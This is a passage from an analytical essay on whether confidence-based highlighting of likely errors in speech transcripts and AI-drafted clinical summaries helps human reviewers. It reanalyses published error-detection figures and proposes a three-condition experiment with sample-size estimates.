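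The evidence for the loss is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that people found errors less often when the underline was missing, but the drop from 82% to 71% was not statistically significant. The researchers also split the results this way only after finding no overall benefit. With 16 people, the true loss could be close to zero or about twice the measured drop.

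Judging by the figures, about 62% of errors had a visible underline, since 0.62 × 92% + 0.38 × 71% gives the overall 84%. Because the gain and the loss were both 11 points, they would have cancelled out if the software had underlined 50% of errors. It underlined slightly more than that, which fits the small average gain.

The same numbers give an estimate for someone who checks only the underlined words:

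0.62 × 92% ≈ 57%

Someone who read only the underlined text would catch 57% of all errors, compared with 81% for people reading plain text. The underlines slightly helped people who still read everything, but people who skipped the rest would have caught about 24 percentage points fewer errors than with plain text. The 57% is a calculation rather than a result, because nobody in the experiment read only the underlined text.

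This loss may be smaller for clinical summaries, for two reasons. First, the participants had just spoken the text and could recognise many errors from memory, so they caught a high proportion without highlighting. Second, without highlighting, they found errors equally well whether the software had been confident (82%) or not (81%). If clinicians instead tend to miss the same errors as the software, as in mammography, they would catch fewer of the unhighlighted errors anyway, so they will lose less by skipping them.

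Checking took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with underlines and 9.0 without, not a significant difference. The time savings depend on skipping text, so highlights are unlikely to save much time for people who read everything, as the CARE pilot also suggests. In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) proposed an editor better suited to skipping. It highlighted suspect words and had a command that moved the cursor straight to the next one. Their simple experiments suggested that such functions could be valuable.

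Speech researchers still have not settled whether confidence scores help people find errors in transcripts. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) describes research on this use of the scores as limited, and cites early studies in which they were unreliable or helped people only a little.

### The missing comparison

The next table shows which conditions each experiment included. The last column shows whether the researchers compared how well people found the same unhighlighted errors when other parts of the text were highlighted and when nothing was.

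| Experiment | Full text, no highlights | Full text with highlights | Highlights only | Same unhighlighted errors compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bedi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vertanen and Kristensson | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A direct test would randomly assign clinicians' reviews of the same summaries to three conditions. Clinicians would compare the whole summary with the record without highlights, do the same with highlights, or check only the highlighted statements. Each clinician should work in all three conditions but see each summary only once, so that nobody remembers an error from an earlier review.

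The researchers need to know every error in advance and should report results separately for wrong statements with a highlight, wrong statements without one, and omissions. They should run the scoring software on every summary, including those shown without highlights, so that they can compare the same kinds of error across conditions, as Vertanen and Kristensson did. The difference between the first two conditions would show how much highlights help people find the errors they mark and how much they make people miss other errors. The third condition, in which people check only the highlights, would show how many more errors they miss by skipping the rest. It would also test the assumption that these people catch nothing outside the highlights, since a clinician might notice a strange dose in the next line.

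An experiment would need about 290 opportunities to catch an unhighlighted error in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 30% to 20%. It would need about 1,000 opportunities in each condition to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 38% to 32% for all wrong statements, as in the earlier example of checking only the highlights. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because errors reviewed by the same clinician or found in the same summary are not independent.

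This experiment is manageable. If each summary contained five wrong statements, 1,000 opportunities to catch one would take 200 reviews per condition, or less than 40 hours of work at the pace of the CARE pilot. An equivalent mammography trial would need hundreds of thousands of women.

However, clinicians would normally meet fewer than five errors per summary, and people search more carefully when errors are common. Xiao's summaries averaged 1.14 unsupported passages, and at that rate the same test would take nearly 900 reviews per condition. Planting errors could reduce the number of reviews needed, but a planted error may get a different uncertainty score from one the model made, which would change what is being tested. The test would be more convincing if it used real errors that experts had found beforehand, with plenty of time to look.

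Clinicians should also use the highlights for some weeks before the test, with the software set to the same accuracy. Readers in Alberdi's 60-case study relied on what they had learned from better software, while people new to a display may not trust it enough to skip anything. The researchers should also time every review. Clinicians who check only highlights will almost certainly finish sooner, and a hospital needs to decide how many wrong doses and missing allergies it would accept for each hour saved.
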